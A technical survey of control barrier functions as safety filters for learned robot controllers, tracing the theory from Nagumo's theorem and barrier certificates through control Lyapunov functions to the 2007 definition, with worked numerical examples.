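# Control barrier functions for filtering the actions of learning-based agents: origins, the link to control Lyapunov functions, and the modern formulation

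## What it means to filter an agent's actions for safety

A control barrier function (CBF) is a tool from control theory that assigns a number to every state a system can be in. The number is zero or more where the system is safe and negative where it is not. A condition limits how fast the number may fall, and as long as the controller picks actions that meet it, a system that starts in a safe state stays safe. Wieland and Allgöwer gave the first definition in 2007. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada loosened the condition in 2014, and the form engineers use today grew out of their version. Much current work applies CBFs to learning agents by placing a CBF-based component between the learned controller and the machine, where it corrects actions that would take the system out of the safe region.

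Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, tried this arrangement on a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 joints. The robot's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, is a neural network that outputs target positions for the leg joints 40 times a second. A second program, running 400 times a second, computes the corresponding torques and checks them against limits on joint angle, joint speed, torque and the distance between the robot's own limbs. It then sends the motors the closest command that satisfies those limits.

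The network had learned to walk by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation for a numerical reward), and its training already discouraged it from breaking several of the limits. On the real robot it still broke some limit 10.04 times a second, which fell to 0.80 with the second program running. Most of that drop came from torque violations, which made up 8.97 of the 10.04 and which clipping the motor commands would also have removed. Violations of the speed limits only fell from 1.05 to 0.80 a second. The group's test on a seven-jointed Kinova arm is better evidence that the second program helps. They started the arm from the manufacturer's default pose instead of the one the policy knew from training. The policy alone drove a joint past its limit, and the arm's own protection shut it down, but the joint stayed within its limit when the second program was running.

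Engineers call the second program a safety filter and call the policy whose proposals it checks the nominal policy. The filter passes an acceptable action unchanged and replaces any other with the nearest acceptable one, which it finds by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. Cohen, Molnar and Ames (2024), in *Safety-Critical Control for Autonomous Systems*, describe this as a "minimally invasive" change to a policy whose safety nobody has yet established. The filter needs a model of the machine but no information about how the policy arrives at its proposals.

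### Why a penalty in training does not rule the behaviour out

An alternative to filtering is to train the agent to avoid dangerous behaviour. A common method subtracts a penalty whenever the agent breaks a rule. Instead of a reward r, the agent receives r − βv, where v measures how badly it broke the rule and β is a weight that the designer picks. A policy can sometimes score higher by breaking the rule and taking the penalty. If cutting across a forbidden corner saves time worth 5 points and incurs a penalty of 3, the best policy cuts the corner, and better training makes the agent more likely to learn that policy. Raising β helps only up to a point. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small weight can permit violations while a large one can make the policy overcautious, because safety and performance compete within the same objective.

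Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested both low and high penalties. They trained policies for a simulated vehicle that had to follow a weaving path while staying within 1.8 m of the lane's centre, although the path swung out to 2.5 m. With a low penalty, the vehicle stayed in bounds in 1.8% of test episodes, and its typical sideways tracking error was 0.53 m. With a high penalty, it stayed in bounds in all 10,000 episodes, but the error rose to 1.11 m. Staying in bounds required some error because the path went past the limit, but the best filtered policy also stayed in bounds every time, with an error of 0.53 m. On a second task, in which a small drone looped under a 3 m ceiling, 47.3% of episodes were safe with the low penalty and 99.9% with the high one.

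A heavy enough penalty can therefore produce an excellent record, but it gives no guarantee about the next episode. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, points out that a system that has succeeded in a million trials can still fail on the next one, and calls a policy that learned from penalties at best "safety-informed", because it can still take any unsafe action. *CBF-RL* (2025) adds that such methods are often sensitive to the choice of penalty weights. These objections seem right, though Kim's applies equally to a filter whose assumptions nobody has checked. Instead of relying on penalties, a filter lets the policy propose any action and checks it just before the machine carries it out.

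### States, inputs and the safe set

To tell which actions are acceptable, one needs a description of how the machine moves. The state x is the list of numbers that fixes its present condition; for a robot arm these are the angles and speeds of the joints. The input u (in reinforcement learning, the action) is what the controller or agent chooses at each moment, from a set U of inputs that the hardware can deliver. Most of the theory concerns control-affine systems, which have the form

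ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

The dot stands for the rate of change over time. The drift term, f(x), is how the state changes when the input is zero, and g(x)u is the change the input adds. Both f and g can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the state, but the input must enter linearly, so doubling u doubles its contribution. A robot arm with motor torques as its inputs fits this form.

A function h of the state defines the safe set C, which contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0 and has its boundary where h(x) = 0. The system is safe as long as its state stays in C. Kim gives the usual example of a disc-shaped obstacle of radius R, for which h is the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus R², so h increases with distance from the obstacle. If a drone flies at constant height near a round pillar with a radius of 1 m, h is 2² − 1² = 3 when the drone is 2 m from the pillar's centre, 0 at the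 pillar's surface, and negative inside the pillar.

The sign convention differs between papers. Zhang and colleagues' harm function is positive in unsafe states, as are the barrier certificates of the 2000s, an earlier proof tool for systems without inputs. Ames, Coogan and colleagues point out in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) that setting B = −h turns one convention into the other. From here on, h ≥ 0 always means safe, and a function with the opposite sign is written as −h after it is first stated.

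Choosing h does not by itself make a system safe. A car travelling at motorway speed one metre from a wall has not hit it yet, but no brake can stop the car in time. Cohen and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, from a safe set, within which some controller can keep the system indefinitely. The two sets coincide in the pillar example if the drone can change its velocity instantly, but they generally differ for machines with inertia.

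### Staying in a set and reaching a goal

Throughout this report, "safe" refers to forward invariance. A set C is forward invariant if every path of the system that starts in C stays in C at all later times. This is a property of the system together with its controller, because the system's path depends on its inputs. It is also relative to the chosen set. In the humanoid experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the set is chosen to protect a bystander, so a robot that falls over counts as safe if it falls away from the person.

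The definition does not require the system to reach a goal. Computer science separated safety from progress before control theory did. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one might prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. It is a safety property that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and a program that never stops at all satisfies it. It is a liveness property that the program eventually stops.

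Ames and colleagues apply this distinction to machines, treating forward invariance as an example of safety and asymptotic stability, the property that a system settles towards a goal state, as an example of liveness. A robot that stays parked is safe with respect to the pillar but never delivers its parcel, while one that collides on the way to its goal achieves liveness without safety. The same separation appeared when Muraccioli and colleagues commanded their simulated humanoid to walk aggressively fast. The filter met the definition of safety in use by removing every violation of the joint and collision limits, but every filtered run ended in a fall.

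Lamport's paper also contains the pattern of proof that the rest of the subject follows. In one example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out, and the task is to show that the buffer always holds between 0 and b messages. The proof checks that the starting state is legitimate, and then that any single step from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state. A drone moves continuously, so it has no "next step" to check, and the proof must use the rate of change of h instead.

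### How fast h may fall

By the chain rule of calculus, the rate at which h changes is the gradient of h (the list of its slopes in each direction of the state) multiplied by ẋ. Putting in the control-affine form splits it in two:

ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u.

The Lie derivative L_f h is the part of ḣ that comes from the drift, and L_g h multiplies the input. In the drone example, let the drone be 2 m due east of the pillar's centre while a wind carries it west, towards the pillar, at 0.5 m/s. The input is the drone's velocity through the air, with east as positive. The gradient of h at that point is 4 in the east–west direction and 0 in the north–south direction, so the drift contributes L_f h = 4 × (−0.5) = −2. If the policy proposes to fly west at 1 m/s, the input contributes 4 × (−1) = −4, which gives ḣ = −6. Flying north contributes nothing, so ḣ = −2. Flying east at 0.5 m/s cancels the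 wind and gives ḣ = 0.

How negative may ḣ be? Far from the pillar there is no reason to forbid an approach, and at its surface there is every reason. A class K function expresses this sliding allowance: it is a function α that is strictly increasing and has α(0) = 0. An extended class K function also accepts negative arguments, which matters if the system ever slips outside the set. The filter then accepts the actions for which

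ḣ ≥ −α(h).

The larger h is, the faster it may fall, but at the boundary it must not fall at all. Cohen and colleagues describe this as the system having to "slow down" as it nears the boundary. Because ḣ depends linearly on u, the condition divides the space of possible actions along a straight line (a plane or its equivalent if the action has more components), with the acceptable actions on one side.

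With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, the drone at 2 m may let h fall at a rate of 3. The proposal to fly west at full speed fails, since it gives −6. The nearest action that passes is to fly west at 0.25 m/s and let the wind do the rest. Closer in, the same calculation becomes stricter:

| Distance from centre (m) | h | Lowest allowed ḣ | Least eastward airspeed (m/s) | Fastest approach over ground (m/s) |
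|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.00 | −3.00 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | −0.21 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

At 1.5 m the drone already has to fly slightly against the wind, and at the surface it has to cancel the wind completely.

The choice of α determines how late the agent starts to slow down. Zhang and colleagues added a CBF filter to a humanoid's walking policy that had been trained without safety terms, and varied the slope of α. Without the filter, the robot kept clear of a protected area in 80.37% of 4,096 simulated walks. With a slope of 0.1, it stayed clear in 99.95% of walks but lost about a tenth of the task reward. With a slope of 5, it lost only about 2% of the reward but stayed clear in just 94.80% of walks. The steeper slope was probably less safe because the filter used a simplified model in which the body can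 change velocity instantly. As Kim explains, a steep α allows a fast approach and then requires hard braking at the last moment, possibly harder than the real motors can manage.

The comparison lemma turns a bound on the rate of change of h into a bound on h itself. For example, a bank account that loses at most a tenth of its balance each day may shrink, but its balance never becomes negative. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019) prove a general version in *Characterizing Safety*. Let w be a comparison quantity that obeys ẇ = −α(w) and starts no higher than h. If ḣ ≥ −α(h) at all times, then h never drops below w (if the equation for w has several solutions, the lemma uses the lowest). To drop below w, h would have to cross it, and at the crossing, where the two are equal, h would have to be falling faster than the condition allows. This argument fails if the slopes are equal at the crossing, so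 the proof first lowers the comparison curve and its slope by a tiny amount and then shrinks that amount to zero.

For the drone, w starts at 3 and obeys ẇ = −w, which gives w = 3e^(−t). So h is at least 1.10 after one second and at least 0.15 after three, and it never becomes negative. The same reasoning covers any extended class K function α. If w starts at zero, it cannot become negative, because −α(w) would then be positive and would push it back up, so h cannot become negative either. Konda and colleagues work out exactly which continuous functions can replace α. These functions need not be increasing, as long as the lowest solution for w that starts at zero never becomes negative.

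The lemma is useful when the model is wrong as well. For the speed limits on their robots' joints, Muraccioli and colleagues take h to be the limit minus the joint's speed, and α(h) = λh. If modelling errors disturb the joint accelerations by at most δ, the lemma gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−λt) − (δ/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

A joint that starts within its speed limit can therefore exceed it by at most δ/λ, provided that the filter can find an acceptable action at every step. This fits the results on the humanoid. In simulation, where the model was nearly exact, the filtered robot broke no limits. On the hardware, the only remaining violations were of joint speed. The robot's official model was more than 8 kg off the real mass and remained imperfect after correction.

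## Proving that a system stays in a set, 1942 to 2006

The condition ḣ ≥ −α(h) constrains an agent everywhere in the safe set. The oldest theorem about forward invariance, from Nagumo's *Über die Lage der Integralkurven gewöhnlicher Differentialgleichungen* (1942), requires less because its condition applies only at the boundary. The theorem covers systems of the form ẋ = f(x), which have no input to choose. A machine with a fixed controller is such a system, since the controller determines u at every state.

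### Nagumo's theorem

In modern notation, suppose that h has a continuous gradient, that this gradient is not zero at any point where h(x) = 0, and that only one path leads on from each state. Then

C is forward invariant if and only if ḣ(x) ≥ 0 at every x where h(x) = 0.

The velocity at each boundary point must point into the set or along its edge. For the drone near the pillar, this condition applies only to the last row of the table.

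For one half of the proof, if ḣ is negative at some boundary point, h becomes negative immediately after a path starts there, so the path leaves C. For the other half, paths are continuous, so they can leave C only through a point where h = 0. If ḣ is strictly positive at all such points, h increases as soon as a path reaches one, so the path stays in C.

The harder case is ḣ = 0, where the path is tangent to the boundary. One way to handle it is to add a small velocity ε∇h to the system, which pushes the state inwards. On the boundary, this raises ḣ by ε|∇h|², which is positive because the gradient is not zero there, so the altered system stays in C. As ε shrinks to zero, the altered paths converge to the original path, which also stays in C because C includes its boundary.

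*Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (Prajna, 2005) gives two examples of what goes wrong without the assumptions. In the first, a point moves along a line at speed 1, and the safe set is x ≤ 0. If h = −x³ describes that set, then ḣ = −3x², which is zero at the boundary, so the inequality holds even though the point leaves the set. The problem is the choice of h, since h = −x describes the same set but gives ḣ = −1, which violates the inequality. In the second example, ẋ = x^(1/3) and h = −x. Again ḣ is zero at the boundary, but the equation allows a point at x = 0 either to stay there forever or to leave along x = (2t/3)^(3/2).

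The condition on the gradient is easy to forget. Ames and colleagues note that the paper that set out the modern CBF did not state it, although its proof relies on it. In *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020) warn that the simple form of the theorem also needs great care when several constraints together define a set with corners, as a robot's joint limits do. For polynomial systems and sets, they give two algorithms that use algebra instead to decide whether a set is invariant.

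A path that touches the boundary without crossing it also has no margin for error. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (Livesay, 2025) proves a counterpart of the theorem for a stricter kind of invariance that allows for added perturbations.

### Controllers that act only at the boundary

Nagumo's theorem is good for checking a finished controller but gives little help in designing one, because it doesn't constrain the controller's behaviour inside the set. A filter that applied the theorem literally would leave the nominal policy unchanged until h reached zero and override it there. If the drone's policy flies west at 1 m/s, the drone approaches the pillar at 1.5 m/s with the wind behind it. The filter does nothing until the drone touches the surface, where its airspeed has to jump from 1 m/s west to 0.5 m/s east. A filter that checks the drone 40 times a second would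 let it travel almost 4 cm between checks.

Invariance control, which a group in Munich worked on in the 2000s, is a more careful version of this design. In *Invariance Control Design for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, Wolff and Buss (2005) start with a nominal controller that ignores the constraints and add a supervisor that can change its commands, which is the same layout as the humanoid's safety filter. While the state is inside the set, the supervisor passes the nominal command unchanged. At the boundary, it computes the largest or smallest input that keeps the state in the set and limits the command to that value.

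To deal with inertia, they build the stopping distance into the set. Suppose a mass is a distance s from a limit and moves towards it at speed v, and that the actuator can slow it at a rate a. It needs a distance v²/(2a) to stop, so the supervisor uses

h = s − v²/(2a)

while the mass approaches the limit, and h = s otherwise. (Their own function has the opposite sign.)

Their example was a simulated 1.54 kg mass on a spring. An electromagnet had to keep its position between 1 and 8 mm and its speed below 10 mm/s. Near the upper limit, they assumed a deceleration of 25.3 mm/s², which they chose so that the electromagnet could deliver it. At full speed the mass needed 2 mm to stop, so the supervisor intervened at 6 mm. The mass moved from 1 mm to 7.4 mm and back without breaking a limit. On the outward trip, the supervisor performed as well as a reference governor, an established method that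 adjusts the target given to the controller instead of the controller's command.

However, the simulation software located the exact moments of switching and restarted its calculation there. A digital controller measures the state only at intervals, so it cannot do this, and Wolff and Buss left digital implementation and robustness for later work. Wolff, Weber and Buss (2007), in *Continuous control mode transitions for invariance control of constrained nonlinear systems*, replaced the switch with a gradual transition. They report that this made the controller more robust to disturbances and to errors in the model's parameters. Wolff and Buss thus moved away from their own boundary-only controller, which is good evidence that the condition has to apply in the interior of the set as well as on its boundary.

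### Barrier certificates

Around the same time that Wolff and Buss were designing controllers, other researchers wanted to prove that existing systems were safe. These included hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes, as a thermostat does. Most methods computed the set of all states that the system could reach, which is very hard for nonlinear systems. Prajna and Jadbabaie avoided that computation in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004).

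Their method needs a set of possible starting states and a set of unsafe states. A barrier certificate is a function B with B ≤ 0 on every starting state, B > 0 on every unsafe state, and Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere, whatever the disturbances do within their assumed range. With h = −B, these conditions become:

- h ≥ 0 on the starting states
- h < 0 on the unsafe states
- ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere.

Because h starts at zero or above and never falls, the system cannot reach a state where h is negative.

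Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Characterization of Safety and Conditional Invariance for Nonlinear Systems*, give an example that one can check by hand. The system ẋ₁ = −10x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ starts in the disc of radius 1 around the origin, and x₂ must never exceed 2. Neither the disc nor the region x₂ ≤ 2 is forward invariant, so the condition in Nagumo's theorem fails for both. However, the certificate h = 1 − x₁²/10 − x₂² is nonnegative on the disc and negative wherever x₂ > 2, and its rate of change along trajectories is 2x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂ = 0. The set where h ≥ 0 is therefore an invariant ellipse that contains the disc and does not intersect the forbidden region.

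A proof that a system stays in a set covers infinitely many starting states and unlimited time, which no number of simulations can do. In Prajna and Jadbabaie's first example, some starting states lie on or next to paths that stay near an unstable equilibrium for arbitrarily long, so no computation over a finite period can determine exactly whether the system stays in the set.

The name "barrier" has two explanations. Ames and colleagues trace it to optimisation, where a barrier function is a term added to a cost to keep the solution out of an undesirable region. The function 1/h is an example. For the drone, it is 0.33 at 2 m from the pillar's centre and 4.8 at 1.1 m, and it grows without bound at the surface. Prajna and Jadbabaie describe the barrier as the surface where a barrier certificate is zero, which lies between the system's paths and the unsafe region. The certificate does not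 grow without bound as 1/h does.

### Finding a certificate by computer

The hard part is finding h. When polynomials describe the system and the sets, a computer can search for a polynomial h by sum-of-squares programming. This method uses the fact that a polynomial is never negative if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals ZᵀQZ for some positive semidefinite matrix Q, where Z is a list of simple products such as x₁ and x₁x₂. A symmetric matrix Q is positive semidefinite if zᵀQz is at least zero for every list of numbers z. Semidefinite programming, a standard kind of convex optimisation, can search for Q and the coefficients of h at the same time.

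The sign conditions need to hold only on particular sets, and a multiplier restricts each condition to its set. If g(x) ≥ 0 describes the starting states, the computer searches for a sum of squares λ such that h − λg is also a sum of squares. On the starting states, both λg and h − λg are nonnegative, so h is too.

Prajna's thesis prints a complete certificate for the system ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂. The system starts within 0.5 of the point (1.5, 0) and must never come within 0.4 of (−1, −1). In the notation of h, the certificate is

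h = 13 − 7x₁² − 16x₂² + 6x₁²x₂² + (7/6)x₁⁴ + 3x₁x₂³ − 12x₁x₂ + 4x₁³x₂.

It is about 3.2 at the centre of the starting disc and −7.8 at the centre of the unsafe one. Prajna's matrix Q amounts to the identity

ḣ = 12(w + 1.25x₂)² + 1.25x₂² + 3(x₂² + 0.5x₁x₂)² + 5.25x₁²x₂²,

with w = x₁ − x₁³/3 − x₁²x₂/2. Every term is a square with a positive coefficient, so ḣ is never negative. Finding this formula takes a computer, but anyone can check it with a pencil.

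Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, so a failed search does not show that the system is unsafe. For a fixed degree of polynomial, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. Prajna cites a successful application to a NASA life-support system with ten continuous variables and six modes.

Some safe systems have no certificate of this kind. Maghenem and Sanfelice, in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, construct one in which the origin is a resting point surrounded by infinitely many circular orbits that shrink towards it, and every path between two circles spirals outwards. A system that starts at the origin stays there, so it is safe even if every other state counts as unsafe. But no continuous function h of the state alone can certify this. Since h must not fall along a path, it must be at least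 as high on each circle as on the circles inside it. Those circles shrink to the origin, so by continuity h must be at least as high on every circle as at the origin. This contradicts the requirement that h be nonnegative at the origin and negative at every other state.

Nagumo's theorem requires ḣ ≥ 0 only at the boundary of the set, but requiring it everywhere makes the search for h a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably. The problem is convex because if two functions satisfy the stronger condition, so does their average. Averaging can break the boundary condition, because the average has its own boundary, where ḣ ≥ 0 need not hold for either function.

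Prajna and Jadbabaie also tried the weaker condition, using a search that alternates between improving h and improving the multipliers. In a hybrid example with three state variables, the first pass used the strong condition and verified safety for disturbances of up to 0.005. The second pass reached 0.625, and the third reached the target of 1. Relaxing the condition therefore helped, but these numbers do not measure exactly how much the strong condition limits the verified range, because the method starts with a small range by design. In 2013, new certificates used a looser condition that kept the search convex.

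However, their 2004 theorem for the weaker condition had a gap. It required Ḃ ≤ 0 only where B = 0 and placed no condition on the gradient, so the point moving along a line at speed 1 is a counterexample. Prajna's thesis fixed this a year later, either by requiring Ḃ < 0 at the boundary or by adding the gradient condition. The version that required Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere was correct from the start.

### From invariant sets to sets that a controller can keep invariant

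A barrier certificate applies to a given controller, while viability theory, developed by the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, concerns whether a suitable controller exists. Nagumo's paper already contained an early form of this question. Ghorbal and Sogokon point out that Nagumo did not assume that paths are unique, and that his original theorem concerns whether at least one path from each state stays in the set. The possibility of several paths is only a mathematical curiosity for the equation ẋ = x^(1/3), but it is central for a machine with an input, because several paths are possible from every state and the controller picks one.

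Ames and colleagues describe this as the step from invariant sets to controlled invariant sets, which some controller can make invariant. At each boundary point, at least one available input must give

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ 0.

Whether the drone can stay outside the pillar depends on its hardware. If its top airspeed is 0.4 m/s, the largest ḣ it can achieve at the pillar's eastern face, against a wind of 0.5 m/s, is 2 × (−0.5 + 0.4) = −0.2. The region outside the pillar is therefore not a controlled invariant set, and no filter can make it one.

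Aubin also extended the condition from the boundary to the whole set, requiring ḣ ≥ −h. Ames and colleagues credit this as the first such extension and note that it is the modern condition with α(h) = h, the choice used for the drone's table. Because the condition takes effect before the system reaches the boundary, the controller no longer has to switch abruptly. But it has no adjustable constant, so a designer cannot use it to make a machine slow down earlier or later. Rescaling h does not help, because multiplying h by 10 multiplies both sides by 10.

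### Behaviour control Lyapunov functions and the question of priority

A version with an adjustable constant appeared in aeronautics in 2006. Petter Ögren and four colleagues used several control Lyapunov functions in parallel for strike missions by unmanned combat aircraft, which have to pursue several objectives at once. A control Lyapunov function is a positive function of the state that some input can always make decrease. *On the similarities between Control Barrier Functions (CBFs) and Behavior Control Lyapunov Functions (BCLFs)* (Ögren, 2021) restates the method and compares it with CBFs.

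Each objective has a function V and a bound b, and the aircraft meets the objective when V ≤ b. The bounds come in levels of priority. In Ögren's example, the first level is to stay at least 10 inches from obstacles. The second adds arrival at the target within 60 seconds, and the third raises the clearance to 20 inches and adds another objective. To keep an objective that it already meets, the aircraft may use only inputs for which

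V̇ ≤ (b − V)/k.

With h = b − V, this is ḣ ≥ −h/k, where k is a time the designer chooses. Suppose k is 2 seconds and the aircraft is 30 inches from an obstacle. If the required clearance is 10 inches, the margin h is 20 inches, so the aircraft may approach at up to 10 inches per second. Raising the required clearance to 20 inches halves the margin and lowers the limit to 5 inches per second. A second rule moves the aircraft up a level by making V fall at some minimum rate for each objective the aircraft does not yet meet.

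Ögren proves that with one objective, one priority level and α(h) = h/k, this method allows exactly the same inputs as a CBF. In both theories, the safe set also attracts states that start outside it. In their history of the subject, Ames and colleagues date the first control version of a barrier certificate to 2007 and credit the extension to the whole set to Aubin's book, which they cite in its 2009 edition. Ögren points out that the 2006 paper had both.

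This claim holds up against the 2007 definition. Wieland and Allgöwer required some input with ḣ ≥ 0, so the earlier paper was also more permissive. The claim is much weaker against Aubin, because the 2009 edition is a reprint of a 1991 book. The equivalence covers only linear α, and it concerns the permitted inputs, not the definitions. A behaviour control Lyapunov function must be able to decrease at and beyond the bound, whereas a CBF must also satisfy its condition inside the safe set.

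Ögren describes the later work as independent of the 2006 paper and says that control researchers were largely unaware of the earlier approach.

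## The first control barrier function, 2007, and its model in control Lyapunov functions

Control engineers had a theory of how to choose inputs that bring a system to a goal long before they had a comparable one for keeping it in a set. Wieland and Allgöwer (2007) extended the earlier theory to safety in *Constructive Safety using Control Barrier Functions*. They started from the control Lyapunov function, which Ögren and colleagues had used for combat aircraft a year earlier, and replaced the Lyapunov function with a barrier certificate. Their definition is so similar to that of a control Lyapunov function that it is easiest to understand by starting with the latter.

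### Lyapunov functions

With a Lyapunov function V, one can prove that a system without inputs settles at a goal state, usually x = 0, without computing the system's paths. V must be zero at the goal and positive everywhere else (positive definite), and its time derivative V̇ must be negative everywhere except at the goal. V must also grow without bound as the state moves away in any direction, because otherwise V could keep falling while the state went to infinity.

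Take a mass on a spring with some friction, where x₁ is the position and x₂ the speed:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂.

The obvious candidate for V is the energy, E = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, but it doesn't quite work. Friction removes energy only while the mass is moving, so Ė = −x₂². At the end of each swing the mass stops for an instant, and there Ė is zero although the mass is not at the goal. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, uses a slightly skewed version of the energy instead:

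V = (3/2)x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂².

Its rate of change is V̇ = −x₁² − x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the goal.

Massera and Kurzweil proved that a smooth Lyapunov function exists for every system that settles at its goal from all starting states without large detours. The theorem gives no practical way to find one, and finding one is usually the hard part for nonlinear systems.

### Control Lyapunov functions and Artstein's theorem

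Now remove the friction and let a motor apply a force u to the mass, so that ẋ₂ = −x₁ + u. With no force, the mass swings forever. With the same V as before,

V̇ = −x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² + (x₁ + 2x₂)u.

If x₁ + 2x₂ is not zero, a large enough force in the right direction makes V̇ negative. If x₁ + 2x₂ = 0, the force has no effect on V̇, but substituting x₁ = −2x₂ gives V̇ = −5x₂², which is already negative. So at every state except the goal, some force makes V fall. V is therefore a control Lyapunov function (CLF) for the motor-driven spring, though the force to apply still has to be chosen.

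The same check works for any control-affine system whose inputs have no limits. A function V that is positive definite and grows without bound is a CLF if

L_f V(x) < 0 at every x ≠ 0 where L_g V(x) = 0.

Wherever the input can affect V, some choice of input makes V decrease, so only the states where the input has no effect need checking. At those states, the drift alone must make V decrease.

Ames and colleagues credit Sontag and Zvi Artstein with the observation behind this definition, which is that one only needs to know that a suitable input exists at each state. Artstein proved in 1983 that a control-affine system has a differentiable CLF if and only if some feedback law u = k(x) stabilises it, where k must vary without jumps everywhere except possibly at the goal. (The exact requirement is local Lipschitz continuity, which also rules out infinitely steep changes.)

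In one direction of the proof, if such a law exists, the system running under it has no free input, so the theorem of Massera and Kurzweil provides a Lyapunov function, which is a CLF. In the other direction, given a CLF V, an input that makes V fall at one state also makes it fall at nearby states. One can therefore cover the space with small patches, pick an input for each and blend the inputs smoothly where patches overlap. The blended input still makes V fall because V̇ depends linearly on u, so any weighted average of inputs that make V fall also makes it fall.

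Some systems that are easy for a person to steer have no differentiable CLF. Sontag's example is a shopping cart that can roll forwards and backwards and turn, but cannot slide sideways. The cart can reach every position, yet a theorem of Roger Brockett implies that no continuous feedback law brings it to rest at a chosen position and angle from all nearby states. If the cart is beside its goal and parallel to it, it has to turn one way or the other first, and the law must switch abruptly between the two turns at some state.

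### Sontag's universal formula

An engineer cannot read an input off Artstein's proof. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, replaced the patches with a formula. Write a for L_f V(x) and b for L_g V(x), and suppose there is one input. The formula is

u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b if b ≠ 0, and u = 0 if b = 0.

Substituting it into V̇ = a + bu gives V̇ = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative unless a and b are both zero. The CLF test allows that only at the goal.

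The formula comes from a standard problem in optimal control. At a fixed state, a and b are just two numbers, and Sontag treats them as the coefficients of an imaginary linear system ẏ = ay + bu. The feedback that minimises the total of u² + b²y² over time is u = −bpy, where p is the positive solution of

b²p² − 2ap − b² = 0.

Solving for p and setting y = 1 gives the formula. Because the cost weights y² by b², it favours small inputs when b is small.

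For a numerical example, take ẋ = x + u, which runs away from zero if left alone, and V = x²/2. Then a = x² and b = x. At x = 2 these are 4 and 2, so

u = −(4 + √(16 + 16))/2 = −4.83,

and ẋ = 2 − 4.83 = −2.83. At every other state the formula gives u = −2.41x in the same way, so the system follows ẋ = −1.41x, and a start at 2 falls to 0.49 after one second.

If the drift already leads to the goal, the formula adds only a small input. For ẋ = −3x + u, the input at x = 2 is only −0.32. A designer who wanted the same final behaviour could have found this input without a CLF, but the formula also works for nonlinear systems without a new derivation.

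At any state other than the goal, the input goes smoothly to zero as b approaches zero, even though the formula divides by b. Where b is near zero, a is negative, so a and the square root almost cancel. The numerator then shrinks roughly as b⁴/(2|a|), much faster than b.

This argument fails at the goal, where a and b are both zero. An example is ẋ = x + x²u, again with V = x²/2. At a positive x, V falls only if the input u is below −1/x. This limit is −10 at x = 0.1 and −100 at x = 0.01, and the formula gives inputs about twice as large in magnitude. V passes the CLF test, but no controller could deliver these inputs all the way to the goal.

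The small control property excludes such cases by requiring that for every ε > 0 there is a distance δ such that, at every state within δ of the goal, some input smaller than ε in magnitude makes V fall. Sontag proved that under this condition the formula is continuous at the goal too. This result depends on the power b⁴. With b² under the root instead, the formula still makes V fall, but for ẋ = x + u it gives an input near −1 just to the right of zero and near +1 just to the left, so the controller would have to switch abruptly at the goal.

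The formula also assumes that the input has no limits. If the input in ẋ = x + u cannot exceed 1 in magnitude, an input of −4.83 isn't available, and x grows from 2 whatever the input. *Universal formulas for feedback stabilization with respect to Minkowski balls* (Malisoff and Sontag, 2000) gives explicit formulas for certain kinds of limits on the input's magnitude. These formulas still require a V that some permitted input can decrease.

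### Wieland and Allgöwer's definition

Several later works restate the 2007 definition, and the version here is theirs. Romdlony (2018), in *Stabilization with Guaranteed Safety of Nonlinear Systems*, and Braun and Kellett, in *On (the existence of) Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, give it in the same form. Given a set of unsafe states, a continuously differentiable function B is a control barrier function if

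- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- B(x) ≤ 0 for at least one state
- L_f B(x) ≤ 0 at every state outside the unsafe set where L_g B(x) = 0.

With h = −B, the function h is negative at every unsafe state and nonnegative somewhere, and wherever the input has no effect on h, the drift must not reduce it. So if the inputs are unbounded, at every state outside the unsafe set some input gives ḣ ≥ 0. Ames and colleagues summarise the definition this way, as do Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. Xu and colleagues also compare the step from barrier certificates to CBFs with Sontag's step from Lyapunov functions to CLFs.

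For the drone near the pillar, h = d² − 1, where d is the distance from the pillar's centre in metres. The gradient of h is zero only at the centre, which is unsafe. Everywhere else the drone's velocity affects h, so h is a valid CBF in the 2007 sense as long as the drone's speed is unlimited.

The paper also supplied a feedback law modelled on Sontag's. In the notation of h and for one input,

u = (−L_f h + √((L_f h)² + γ(L_g h)⁴))/L_g h,

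with u = 0 where L_g h = 0. The constant γ > 0 is a setting for the designer, and Sontag's original has γ = 1. Under this law ḣ equals the square root, so h never falls outside the unsafe set. A system that starts where h ≥ 0 should therefore stay there.

Wieland and Allgöwer assumed that the system starts in that set. Romdlony also allowed it to start at states that are not unsafe but where h is negative, provided that the region of these states does not touch the unsafe set. A path from there must reach h = 0 before it can reach an unsafe state, and after that it stays on the safe side.

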